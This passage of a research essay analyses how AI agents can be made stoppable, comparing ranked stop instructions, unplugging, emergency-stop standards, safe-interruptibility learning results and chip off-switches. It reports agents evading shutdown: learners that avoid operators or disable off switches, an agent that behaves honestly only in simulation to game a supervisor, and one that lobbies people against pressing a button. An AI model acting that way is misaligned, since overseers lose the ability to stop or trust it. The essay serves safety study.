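where B_max is the sum of the four safety weights plus B times the task weight. This condition is much more restrictive than it looks. The smallest margin is less than the weight on low impact, α₄. B_max is more than 4α₄, because the three heads above low impact all have larger weights. Putting these into the condition gives 1 > 8γ / (1 - γ), so γ must be below 1/9.

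No choice of weights avoids this limit. An agent covered by the theorem values a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now, and a reward two rounds away at less than an eighty-first, but designers of agents for long tasks usually want γ close to 1. The bound on the failure rate also multiplies the agent's errors by the sum 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + ..., with one term per round. For a ten-round task, that sum exceeds 400 million when γ is below 1/9, so even tiny errors make the guarantee uninformative. The single-round theorem is a solid result about a simple game, but the multi-round one offers little assurance about an agent that has learned its heads and plans ahead.

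### Very small probabilities

An agent that strictly ranks obeying a stop order above its task may keep putting off the task if it is unsure whether it will manage to obey. Suppose it compares options first by the probability that it will comply with a stop order, and considers the task only when those probabilities are exactly equal, which would rarely happen. It can clear the file server with a 99.9999% chance of complying if asked to stop, or spend the day testing its network connection and raise the chance to 99.99991%. The agent tests the connection, however valuable the job is, and the next day it would find something else to test.

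Benavoli and colleagues discuss a related difficulty with a different rule. A robot that ranks "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to take the car to fetch coffee, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone. They argue that "comply with shutdown" is more tractable because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an autopilot. This addresses doubts about what the order means and what happens after it, but not the objection about tiny probabilities. That objection doesn't arise in their game because the robot chooses directly whether to shut down. Their model also excludes mistaken stop orders, since it confines human error to preferences about the task.

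A designer can avoid part of the problem by ranking actions instead of probabilities. Nayebi's deference head gives +1 for waiting, however likely the switch is to work. His switch-access head uses a probability, but it penalises changes in either direction, so the agent gains nothing by making the switch more reliable. Taken literally, the formula also penalises an agent for repairing a broken switch, even though Soares and colleagues would want the agent to repair it.

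The low-impact head is more exposed, since almost any useful action slightly changes the prospects of some other goal. Finite weights help because they let the agent accept a very small impact to do the task. If c is the smallest impact penalty that must outweigh the task, the weight on low impact has to be more than 2B/c times the weight on the task. A valuable enough task can still outweigh a penalty smaller than c. With B at 1, the ratio must exceed 4 when c is 0.5 and 2,000 when c is 0.001.

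When c is very small, Nayebi suggests either rounding impacts up to fixed steps or ignoring those below a tolerance. Rounding up preserves the ranking but penalises even trivial impacts. A tolerance lets the agent work, but a long series of actions could together do a lot of damage while each stayed below the limit. Someone also has to decide how much risk to ignore, which lexical priority was supposed to make unnecessary.

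### Stop requests in OpenAI's Model Spec

Developers of language models write their rankings in prose. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, sets out a "chain of command" with five levels of authority. In the version of October 2025, they are, from highest to lowest:

- root rules, which come only from the document itself and which nobody can override in a conversation;
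- system instructions, which come from OpenAI;
- developer instructions, from the businesses and programmers who build on the model;
- user instructions;
- guidelines, which context alone can override.

Ranking shutdown above all other instructions is close to lexical priority. A lower-ranked message cannot change how the model applies a higher rule, even by claiming that thousands of people will die otherwise.

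The chain ranks messages by who sent them, so a stop request has the authority of its sender. If a user asks for a clean-up and then types "stop", the second message takes precedence because later instructions supersede earlier ones at the same level. A developer's instruction always to finish a clean-up once it had started would formally outrank the user's "stop", although the model must also consider the intent behind that instruction. The flag on the file server has no authority of its own because the model treats it as tool output, which it should ignore unless someone with authority has told it to act on such output. This protects the agent from forged stop orders, but the operator has to give the flag its authority in advance.

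Some root rules deal with shutdown more directly, saying that the model must not adopt "evading shutdown", self-preservation or the accumulation of resources as a goal. It may consider such things only where doing so is strictly instrumental to following the chain of command. The exception matters because the robot in the coffee example avoids its off switch to finish a job someone gave it. If the person ordering the shutdown has the authority to order it, evading it cannot count as following the chain. The wording is less clear about a shutdown that nobody in the chain ordered, such as an automatic server restart halfway through the job.

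Another root rule requires the user and the model to share a clear understanding of the scope within which the model may act on its own. Every scope must include a shutdown timer, after which the model must stop until someone confirms a new scope. This reverses the usual arrangement, since the agent stops unless a person renews its permission. If the model delegates work, its subagents must respect later changes to the scope, including "stop-work requests". Before taking an irreversible step, the model should prepare for an abrupt shutdown, for example by making a backup. OpenAI proposes recording the scope in a structured form, with fields such as the latest permitted time, so that the platform can enforce it. If a host program cut off the agent at that time, the timer would control the agent rather than instruct it to stop.

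The model may object, but OpenAI compares it to a conscientious employee who can politely push back and still respects the user's final decision. An instruction that the model suspects is mistaken does not apply, so a model could in principle disregard an unwelcome "stop" by treating it as a mistake. However, it should ask for confirmation before doing anything that could have serious consequences, and an agent that waits for an answer before deleting more files has in effect paused. If two root principles conflict, the model should default to inaction.

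OpenAI warns that asking people to confirm trivial actions could teach them to approve everything automatically. Nayebi's agent, which asks before every action, would be especially likely to do this. His single-round theorem would still hold if the operator stopped reading the proposals, but the agent's deference would then do little to prevent mistakes.

### When the agent does not apply the ranking

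Even a top-ranked stop instruction works only if the agent's policy applies the ranking. It is still an instruction under the working test, because the relevant policies include ones that never learned the ranking, learned it wrongly or lost it later. Supporters of the approach acknowledge the gap between describing such an agent and building one. Benavoli and colleagues leave implementing a lexicographic utility to future work. The 2025 version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* called the design implementable and proposed scoring a language model's deference by the probability it assigns to a stop token. The version published in February 2026 says that the results are not a turn-key solution for current language models.

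Nayebi also considers an attacker who rewrites the agent's values. He proves that no procedure can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, he constructs an agent that violates corrigibility if and only if the program halts. A procedure that could judge every agent would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. An auditor can still check a limited number of steps, and so could certify an agent for a fixed period but not indefinitely.

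OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that the company's production models do not yet fully reflect the document. Training can lag behind changes to the text or accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts it, and no training process covers every situation. A model may also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations. This is a particular problem for a stop instruction, because operators may need it most in situations nobody anticipated during training.

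## Unplugging as an instruction that physics enforces

Pulling the plug works even if the agent's policy gives stop instructions no weight. One explanation is that unplugging is another instruction to stop, which differs from the others only in that the agent cannot disobey it. On this view, people direct a machine only by telling it what to do, and physics enforces some of those instructions. No author seems to have defended the view in quite these words, but closely related ideas appear in the study of rules for computer systems and in processor design.

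### Rules that nobody can break

A railway can put its platforms behind ticket barriers, or it can let everyone board and fine passengers who haven't paid. Researchers who study multi-agent systems, in which many programs or people interact, call the first approach regimentation and the second regulation. Regimentation makes it impossible to break a rule, while regulation leaves it possible and tries to ensure that participants choose not to. *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) credits Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot with introducing the distinction to the field.

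Bench-Capon, in *Transition Systems for Designing and Reasoning about Norms*, illustrates ways of securing compliance with two machine gunners who must delay an enemy until reinforcements arrive, though each has a reason to run away. The army can chain them to their guns, shoot deserters, or train them to be loyal enough to stay. Pulling the plug on an agent resembles chaining the gunners, because neither depends on a choice to comply. Penalising an agent for ignoring a stop instruction resembles shooting deserters, and giving it an objective that favours compliance resembles training soldiers to be loyal.

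Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, define regimentation formally. They represent a system as a set of states connected by actions and label some of the states as violations. Let R_a be the set of transitions (w, w′) in which action a leads from state w to state w′. Regimenting a rule replaces R_a with

R′_a = R_a − {(w, w′) : the rule applies in w, and w′ is a violation}

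Unplugging the agent removes the forbidden transitions. A penalty would only make the states they lead to less attractive, so breaking the rule would be irrational but still possible.

On the file server, the rule might be that the agent may not delete anything after the operator says "stop". Regimenting this rule means removing the delete action from every state in which the operator has given that order. But the operator probably wants the agent to halt altogether, which requires removing more actions. Bench-Capon points out that an obligation removes every action except the required one, whereas a prohibition removes only one. If halting is one of the agent's five possible actions, the system has to block the other four. Cutting the power blocks them all at once, including useful ones such as restoring a folder that the agent deleted by mistake.

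Not every rule can work this way. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) observes that regimenting all actions is often difficult or impossible. Noriega and colleagues illustrate the limit with a bank, whose software can make it impossible to overdraw an account but cannot prevent a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. *Governing Governance* (2017) adds that regimentation leaves no room for exceptions, such as a driver who needs to break the speed limit in an emergency. An agent that receives a typed "stop" while restoring a folder could finish first if its policy allowed it, whereas a power cut would leave the folder half restored.

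Grossi and colleagues describe a more flexible form of enforcement, in which the system lets an action happen and reverses it if the result breaks the rule. If the rule forbids throwing a six, players can still throw the dice, and the system undoes any throw that comes up six. Similarly, a host program could move files to a holding folder and erase them after an hour, unless the operator says "stop" before then, in which case it would put them back. This method doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation either, and it helps an operator who notices the problem late.

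### Instructions that a processor cannot refuse

A more literal example is "halt", an instruction that programs can give to the x86 processors used in many personal computers. It stops the processor until an interrupt or a reset wakes it. The processor executes it in the same way as an instruction to add two numbers and has no mechanism for refusing either. A stop command can therefore be an ordinary instruction and still be impossible to disobey.

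The halt instruction comes from within the program, but an operator needs to stop a program from outside. An interrupt comes from outside and signals the processor to suspend its current work and run a short piece of software called a handler. Software can make an x86 processor ignore most interrupts by clearing a single bit, the interrupt flag. The processor responds to a non-maskable interrupt even when the flag is clear, so engineers use it for serious events such as hardware faults.

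A non-maskable interrupt guarantees only that the processor runs the handler, though it looks like an order that nobody can ignore. The handler is also software, and it may halt the machine, record an error, or return to the interrupted program. The signal has traditionally reached the processor through its own pin, because engineers wanted a signal that software could not easily refuse. The rival view likewise describes unplugging as a separate route.

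### The appeal of a single kind of input

The view is attractive mainly because it is simple. A designer can describe each signal by what it requires and how strongly the machinery enforces it, without dividing signals into commands and controls. A typed "stop" has no enforcement, a power cut has complete enforcement, and a host program that blocks only some delete commands falls in between.

Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020) similarly treats the agent, its sensors, the people around it, their institutions and the weather all as "physics processes". One function, p, gives the probability of each possible next state of the world. A person pressing a button is part of p, just like an apple falling from a tree. The model shows that a formal account of shutdown doesn't need a basic distinction between telling a machine something and acting on it, though Holtman doesn't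 claim that unplugging is an instruction.

The view also explains why unplugging works whatever task the agent was given. A processor can't execute any instructions without electricity, so the operator doesn't need more authority than the person who assigned the task, or a better argument for stopping.

### Who receives the command

An instruction normally has a recipient, but it is unclear who receives one when an AI is unplugged. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) applies the distinction between a model and its host program to this question. Output in which a model resists shutdown has no effect until the program acts on it. The program is conventional software, so people can stop it by conventional means, such as revoking a credential (a password or digital key), closing an account or cutting a connection.

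Suppose the file server's operator revokes the agent's login without the model receiving any message. The model requests another deletion, the server rejects the request, and the files survive. If the revocation was an instruction, its recipient was the server's login system. If the operator instead cuts the power to the machine running the model, the model cannot even send a request. It would be strange to say that it had complied. Bench-Capon makes the same point about regimentation in general, noting that agents do not choose to conform, because the system has removed any alternative.

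It is therefore reasonable to call unplugging an instruction to the machinery, but misleading to call it an instruction to the model. Perez notes that a deployed system usually includes software that drives the model, connectors through which the model calls tools, and the outside services that those connectors reach. Stopping one of these may leave the others running, so an operator who says "I told it to stop" hasn't specified which part they mean.

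An unbreakable rule may not be a rule at all. Noriega and colleagues suggest that a constraint nobody can violate looks more like a physical law, such as the conservation of energy, than a norm. Jones and Sergot (1995), in *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems*, argue that a logic of obligation matters as soon as we need to distinguish what ought to be the case from what is the case. Once the operator has pulled a perfect plug, the two always coincide.

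A defender of the view could reply that real plugs are imperfect. If a backup battery keeps the server running, the deletions ought to have stopped but have not, so the language of obligation is useful again. That is fair, but "ought" here describes what the operator wanted from the equipment. An engineer investigating the failure would examine the battery and would learn nothing from the agent's attitude to orders.

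### An order to ignore stop requests

Suppose a manager has told the agent to ignore all stop requests until the clean-up is finished. If the operator types "stop", the two instructions conflict, and the agent's policy determines which one the agent follows, perhaps by comparing the senders' authority. If the operator pulls the plug instead, the agent shuts down regardless of the manager's instruction, because no part of the system compares that instruction with the loss of power.

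The difference can be put in terms of the earlier test, where h is the probability that a signal halts the system. Let q be the probability that the policy decides to stop in response to the signal, and let e be the probability that the machinery halts the system if the policy does not. Assuming that a decision to stop always takes effect,

h = q + (1 − q)e

Suppose the manager's message lowers q from 0.6 to 0.1.

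| Signal | e | h without the message | h with the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed "stop" that only the model reads | 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Typed "stop" that an imperfect host program also acts on | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Power cut | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The message changes the policy's decision but not how the machinery works. Someone who regards unplugging as an instruction can accept this and say that the manager's order is less well enforced than the operator's. Processors offer a precedent, since the instruction that clears the interrupt flag blocks ordinary interrupts but not non-maskable ones. Even this depends on the equipment, because software on IBM-compatible PCs could block non-maskable interrupts by setting a bit in a register outside the processor. A designer can't tell from the wording of two orders which will prevail, and has to look at how the machine is built.

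### Whether the agent's ranking matters

When e is 1, the agent's ranking of instructions has no effect on whether it halts, so an agent that gives shutdown lexical priority stops at the same moment as one that ranks it last. When e is lower, raising q by some amount raises h by (1 − e) times that amount. At e = 0.9, for example, raising q from 0.6 to 1 raises h only from 0.96 to 1.

Unplugging an agent stops the process it uses to choose between considerations, so it is a mistake to treat the plug as the highest-ranked instruction among them. A typed instruction, by contrast, is described by Perez as only another consideration that the model weighs, however firmly it is worded.

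Unlike a plug, a ranking lets an agent take account of who is asking. In a case Perez cites, a stranger took on the owner's display name and told an agent to shut down. The agent obeyed, and also wiped its files and handed over its administrative rights. An agent that verified the sender could have refused. A plug works for anyone who can reach it. Any passer-by may likewise press an escalator's stop button, though an unnecessary stop can injure riders. People still have to decide who may order a physical stop, but they enforce that decision with locked doors and access lists.

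### The same predictions, but different tests

The view that unplugging is a separate channel describes the same event in a different order. With probability e, the channel overrides the agent. Otherwise the policy decides, and it stops with probability q. This gives

h = e + (1 − e)q

Both formulas simplify to q + e − qe. If q is 0.6 and e is 0.9, both give 0.96. The two views predict the same behaviour for a fixed policy and a channel that nobody has tampered with, so no record of when the system halted could show which is right.

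Designers must, however, specify different things for an instruction and a channel. An instruction needs clear wording, an authorised sender and a place in the agent's order of priorities. For a channel, designers must specify where it intervenes, which actions it blocks, who may use it and what safe state it leaves the system in. Standards for emergency stops on industrial machines deal with the kinds of questions that a channel raises.

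A designer tests an instruction by sending it to the model and counting how often the model complies. The best way to test a channel is to replace the model with a short script that requests another deletion on every turn, whatever it reads, then trigger the stop and count the deletions that follow. If 100 independent trials produce no failures, the engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

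Testing only the complete system can hide a broken channel. Suppose the system halts in 99% of trials with the real model. The model might comply 99% of the time while the channel does nothing (q = 0.99, e = 0), or the channel might work 99% of the time while the model ignores every request (q = 0, e = 0.99). If an update to the model then sets q to 0.1, the first system halts 10% of the time and the second still halts about 99% of the time. The instruction view allows an engineer to measure q and e separately, but it starts from the claim that disobedience is impossible, which amounts to assuming that e is 1 when the engineer needs to check that.

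The view also leaves out what the agent does before anyone pulls the plug. The formula treats e as a constant, and the formal definition of regimentation removes transitions without accounting for whether the agent could restore them. In one of Holtman's simulations, an agent runs a car factory and earns more from petrol cars until people press a button that changes its reward. It switches to electric cars as soon as they press the button, as instructed. Until then, if it can influence them at all, it diverts part of the factory's capacity to lobbying them to press it later.

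## Shutdown as a separate channel that overrides the agent

If shutdown is a separate channel, its designer does not have to predict how the agent will interpret a stop signal. The channel bypasses the agent's decision-making, and engineers can build and test it like any other safety equipment. Factories used such channels to stop dangerous machines long before any machine could weigh an order against its task. AI researchers have since defined the idea formally, and one recent proposal would build the channel into the chips that run AI models.

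### Emergency stops on machines

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), is the international standard for emergency stops. It applies to all machines except hand-held or hand-operated ones and those on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The stop must be available at all times, and it "shall override all other functions and operations in all operating modes". But it must not impair other protective functions, such as releasing trapped people or suppressing a fire.

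A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop. The stop then lasts until a person deliberately resets it, and no start command can override it before then. Resetting the button must not start the machine either. A typed "stop" doesn't last in this way, because an agent that obeys it may resume five minutes later if it receives another message to carry on.

ISO also requires a design that lets people decide to press the button without considering the effects. Engineers have to consider those effects in advance, so that the stop creates no new hazards and needs no further intervention. An emergency stop should work equally well for someone who knows only that something looks wrong. This is almost the reverse of the off-switch game, where a stop is valuable because of what the operator knows about the action.

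Under the standard, an emergency stop can supplement guards and other safeguards but not replace them. Leuze, a sensor manufacturer, ranks it below technical protection and changes to the machine's design, because a person has to trigger it. Each button has a "span of control", the predetermined section of machinery that it stops. On the file server, the operator would need to know whether the button stops the model, the host program, the server's scheduled jobs, or all three.

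### Cutting the power and stopping safely

A second standard, IEC 60204-1, covers the electrical equipment of machines and defines three categories of stop by what happens to the power supply of the actuators (the motors and cylinders that produce motion). A manual from JVL, a motor manufacturer, reproduces the definitions. The last column below shows how they apply to the file server.

| Category | Power to the actuators | Motion | File-server equivalent |
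|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off immediately | Uncontrolled | Cut the server's power |
| 1 | On until the machine has stopped, then off | Controlled | Refuse new deletions, finish the current disk write, then end the agent's process |
| 2 | Stays on after the machine has stopped | Controlled | Pause the agent and keep its session open |

According to Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a robot in a category 2 stop also keeps to its planned path while it slows down. JVL notes that an emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, depending on a risk assessment of the machine. This rules out category 2, which leaves the motors live.

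Cutting power immediately is not always safer. Leuze notes that a vertical axis without a brake can fall even after the compressed-air supply has shut off safely. A heavy machine may coast for some time, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the area until it stops. ISO mentions magnetic chucks, which hold a workpiece in place, as equipment that may have to keep running during a stop. A chuck that lost its grip could release a spinning piece of metal. Perez describes a similar problem in chemical plants, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the release that operators were trying to prevent.

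A category 1 stop gives the machine time to halt properly and then removes the power. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, a page of the IRC5 robot controller's product manual, says the motors brake the robot for about one second before the controller cuts their supply. Software engineers use the same pattern when they send a program SIGTERM, wait a few seconds, and send SIGKILL if it is still running.

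An AI agent could be stopped the same way. The operator tells it to stop, gives it ten seconds to finish what it is writing, and then ends its process. The agent's policy affects how tidily it stops, but not whether it is still running after ten seconds. By the working test, the message counts as an instruction and the deadline as control. A misbehaving agent could use the ten seconds to delete thousands more files, so the host program should refuse new deletions as soon as the operator gives the order.

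### Interruption as a temporary change of policy

A reinforcement-learning agent, unlike a factory machine, may learn from being stopped. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) describe a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or fetch them from outside. Fetching is more important, so the designers give it a larger reward. But half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. The robot earns nothing on those trips, so it has more reason to stay inside and sort. The designers chose the right rewards, but the shutdowns distorted what the robot learned from them. Deleting the interrupted trips from the training data is likely to introduce a bias too.

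Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a change in the agent's behaviour instead of an event in its environment. The signal temporarily replaces the agent's policy π with an interruption policy, written π_INT, such as "stop moving" or "step away from the cliff". Let I(h) indicate, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the history h calls for an interruption. Let θ be the probability that the interruption then takes effect. The agent's behaviour becomes

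INT(π)(a | h) = θ I(h) π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ I(h)) π(a | h)

The parameter θ is the probability that the override works once someone has pressed the button, so it describes the equipment and not the operator. If θ and I(h) are both 1, the second term disappears and π has no effect on what the agent does.

An agent is safely interruptible if the policy it learns while being interrupted becomes as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions. This must hold for any rule about when to interrupt and any interruption policy, with θ, which scales the probability of interruption, rising towards 1 over time. In effect, the agent should learn to act as though no one will ever interrupt it again.

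Whether a learning algorithm meets this condition depends on how it estimates the value of its actions. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table Q(s, a), which estimates the long-run value of taking action a in state s. After each step, both adjust the relevant entry towards a target made up of the reward r and the value of the next state s′, discounted by γ:

- Q-learning's target is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over every action a′ available in the next state;
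- Sarsa's target is r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually comes next.

Sarsa updates its value estimates using the action the agent takes next, so an interruption that changes this action also changes the estimates. Q-learning's estimates are not affected in this way because it updates them using the available action with the highest value, which an interruption cannot change.

A two-square grid adapted from Orseau and Armstrong's example shows the consequence. On the left square, the agent can stay and get a reward of 0.9, or step right and get 1. On the right square, it gets 1 for every turn it stays, but half the time an interruption sends it back to the left square with no reward. Each turn of delay halves the value of a future reward (γ = 0.5).

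| Algorithm | Value of staying left | Value of stepping right | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1.9 | 2.0 | Step right |
| Sarsa | 1.8 | 1.63 | Stay left |

Q-learning values the right square at 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2, as if the interruptions never happened. Sarsa includes the interruptions in its estimate and values the square at about 1.27. The Sarsa agent therefore learns to avoid its operator by staying where no one interrupts it, even though it has no representation of the operator.

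Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by updating its table with an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even when an interruption has imposed a different action. They also prove a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that learns to act optimally in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real machine could run this agent, but it is a useful counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being stopped.

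These proofs require interruptions to fail sometimes, because the agent must keep exploring while it learns. One of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules sets θ = 1 − c′/log t after t steps, where c′ is a constant no larger than 1. With c′ = 1, the button would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. A smaller constant makes the button more reliable but slows exploration wherever people interrupt. An emergency stop designed to fail sometimes would not satisfy ISO. Designers can avoid the conflict by training the agent first and adding a fully reliable override afterwards, but that doesn't help if the agent keeps learning in use.

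Ignoring interruptions is also sometimes a mistake. If the file server restarts at 2 a.m. every night, the agent should save its work beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions as an open problem that may need a completely different solution.

### Which learning algorithms adapt to an override

Langlois and Everitt generalise this work with the function P_A from the first section, which gives the probability of each executed action when the agent follows a given policy. Their model, the modified-action Markov decision process, covers a supervisor's override, a damaged motor, and a filter that inspects the whole policy before letting the agent act. *Discovering Agents* (2022) restates the model so that the agent's decision affects the world only through a second variable, the possibly overridden decision, which the agent cannot observe when it chooses.

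An agent can avoid overrides in two ways. It can steer towards situations in which they are less likely, for example by disabling an off switch. It can also choose its present action, or shape its whole policy, so as not to trigger one. Langlois and Everitt show that the learning algorithm determines which of these the agent picks up:

- Q-learning picks up neither, and converges to the policy that would be best if every chosen action took place.
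- Virtual Sarsa, which updates its estimates with the agent's own choice of next action, also picks up neither.
- Empirical Sarsa, which updates with the executed action, takes account of future overrides but not of an override of its current action, so it can pick up only the first.
- Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and favour those with the highest total reward, can pick up both.

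They tested all four on a task with imperfect supervision. The agent chooses between a simulated job and a real one, and gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. Doing the job honestly earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the scoring earns 1 and 3. If the agent lands in the real job, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor replaces its real action with "abort", which carries a penalty of 3. The average rewards below follow from these values, and an honest agent would average 1.8. The last column reports a separate test, a small grid in which the agent can disable its off switch on the way to a goal.

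| Algorithm | Job it chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | Leaves it alone |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | Leaves it alone |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 | Disables it |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Honest | Exploits | 2.7 | Disables it |

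In the supervision task, each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 training runs. Evolution strategies earned the most reward by behaving well only in simulation. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa earned the least, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably preferable because the supervisor caught them every time and could see that the scoring was flawed. The off-switch results were less stable, and individual runs of Virtual Sarsa switched back and forth between strategies.

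Ignoring changes to its actions in this way harms an agent when the changes come from damage. In another grid, a bottle of whisky lies on the agent's path. Drinking it brings a small reward but makes most later moves random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drink it because they ignore the random moves, just as they ignore moves forced by an operator. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies, the two that disable the off switch, avoid the whisky. A designer can sometimes get both cases right by modelling damage as part of the environment and interruptions as overrides, but has to decide in advance which changes are damage and which are interruptions.

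It is unclear how far these results extend to language models. Developers commonly train them with policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly according to the reward it earns, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Overrides don't bias what Q-learning learns, but the behaviour of evolution strategies suggests that designers shouldn't expect the same of a model trained by policy search.

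### Carey's verified module

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the override exists and study what the agent learns from it, while Carey examines which parts of the system have to work for an override to succeed. His game with the reversed sign showed that a stop can fail when the agent's model of what people want fails, so he prefers a small module that engineers can check separately.

If a stop in a hypothetical design depends on 20 separate parts, and each has a 99% chance of being right, all 20 are right only about 82% of the time. A stop that depends on one such part works 99% of the time, and engineers can concentrate their checking on that part.

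Carey therefore sets three requirements:

- a small, verified module that watches for shutdown commands can override the system's actions;
- the system has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module;
- the system has some small incentive to keep the module.

All three should hold even if the designers made mistakes in the reward function, the prior or the set of available actions. On the file server, the module could be a short program that runs under its own account and checks for a stop order before passing any file operation to the disk. It wouldn't need information about which folders are valuable, so it could be short enough to verify.

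The first requirement describes a channel, but the other two describe the agent. Those two are easy to confuse, and Q-learning shows why Carey needs both. An agent that ignores overrides meets the second requirement because it has no reason to disable its off switch, but it fails the third because it has no reason to protect the switch either. If the shortest route to its goal crossed the button that disables the switch, the agent would take that route, much as the file-server agent would delete the flag along with every other old file.

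The third requirement is meant to prevent this, but a small incentive to keep the module only works when the agent would gain less by dismantling it. If keeping the module is worth 1 unit to the agent, it will dismantle the module to gain 2 units but not to gain 0.5. Carey thinks it is quite feasible to describe a value-learning system that meets all three requirements, but does not provide one. Until someone does, designers have to rely mainly on placing the module where the agent cannot reach it.

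### Off-switches inside AI chips

A shutdown module built into the processor is about as far out of the agent's reach as it can be. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across every AI chip. Each block does a simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stops when its authorisation runs out.

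Authorisation works as follows:

- the block generates a nonce, a random 128-bit number that it uses only once, and sends it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner;
- the authoriser uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that nonce;
- the block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry and, if the licence is genuine, adds to its usage allowance;
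- each operation reduces the allowance by one, and the block halts its part of the chip when the allowance reaches zero.

The allowance also starts at zero whenever someone turns the chip on. An old licence is useless because it doesn't match the new nonce, and an attacker who dismantles the chip finds no secret key inside it.

The authoriser triggers this kind of switch by ceasing to issue licences, so no one has to send an "off" signal. Petrie chose this design, known as a deadman's switch, because no signal can reliably reach a shielded, offline chip in an unknown location. Under the working test, the signal is the decision to withhold the next licence, and the chip halts regardless of the policy it is running.

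The number of blocks is the main defence against tampering. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits around them, whereas in computer security a single weakness is usually enough. With 10,000 blocks on a chip, that means more than 5,000 delicate alterations. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use only about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

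Petrie designed the switch to restrain people more than agents. The main adversary he considers is a secret, billion-dollar project that wants to unlock chips in large numbers. The switch is also slow, because he recommends licences that last for days so that a network failure does not halt legitimate work. An agent that was deleting contracts would finish long before its chip's licence ran out. A shorter licence would stop the agent sooner but make outages more disruptive. Emergencies require a faster channel in addition to the switch.

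The design is for future chips. Random number generators and signature-checking circuits of the right size already exist, but leading chip designers would have to fit them into their products. New chips take years to develop, and replacing those already in use would take longer. A faulty block could halt legitimate work. A data centre cut off from the internet for security would have to let out about 10 kilobytes of nonces. Outsiders would need to inspect the design, the manufacturing and how the keys are handled before they could trust the switch. Petrie leaves licences for particular models or workloads to future research. He also sets aside the question of who should authorise chips, though he mentions national regulators and the parties to an international agreement as candidates.

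Weaker versions could arrive sooner. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) estimates that existing chips could check licences in firmware, the low-level software built into a device, within about a year if they have certain common security features, which public documents suggest the H100 has. But firmware may have single points of failure that a skilled attacker with physical access could exploit. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a separate processor, housed in a tamper-proof enclosure, that could require an unexpired licence for large computations. It acknowledges that early versions may have to compromise on security.

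Commercial pressure may be a bigger obstacle than engineering. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that security experts favoured dedicated security regions on chips, which leading AI chips lack. Tightening security on the chip can mean delaying or replacing the whole product, and one expert said it was "very difficult" to persuade hardware companies to accept that trade-off.

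### Perez's argument against relying on instructions

Perez's argument implies that a developer cannot avoid the expense of override equipment by writing a better instruction. He argues that a model weighs even a firm instruction against other considerations, and that moving the instruction to a more authoritative place in the prompt does not change this. He concludes that a stop must rest on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. Law cannot make a stop inside the agent reliable by requiring one, but it can determine where people must be able to interrupt a system and who must provide the means.

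Supporters of lexical priority could object that a properly ranked agent does not weigh a stop order. Perez's premise is too strong as a claim about every possible agent. He bases it on experiments with current language models, and acknowledges that these show what models can do, not how often they do it. But his conclusion requires only that a particular model may not have learned the ranking, since the operator then needs a stop that works without it. Perez also observes that Benavoli and colleagues' ranking solution works only if the surrounding infrastructure can take the system to a safe state. Even an agent that always obeys may need equipment of the kind ISO describes.

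Perez cautions that, besides a switch, stopping something requires a person with the authority to act, evidence that justifies acting, and agreement about whose judgement counts. He recounts an accident at a Massachusetts railway station in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. That button might well score h = 1 on the working test, because h measures what happens after someone presses it.

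## Whether a capable agent would interfere with the shutdown channel

A separate shutdown channel can stop an agent that would disobey a command, but only if the agent has not interfered with the channel. Buttons, wires, licences and the people who use them are part of the world the agent acts on, so a capable agent can affect them. The main objection to relying on an override is that the designer still needs the agent's cooperation before anyone sends the signal.

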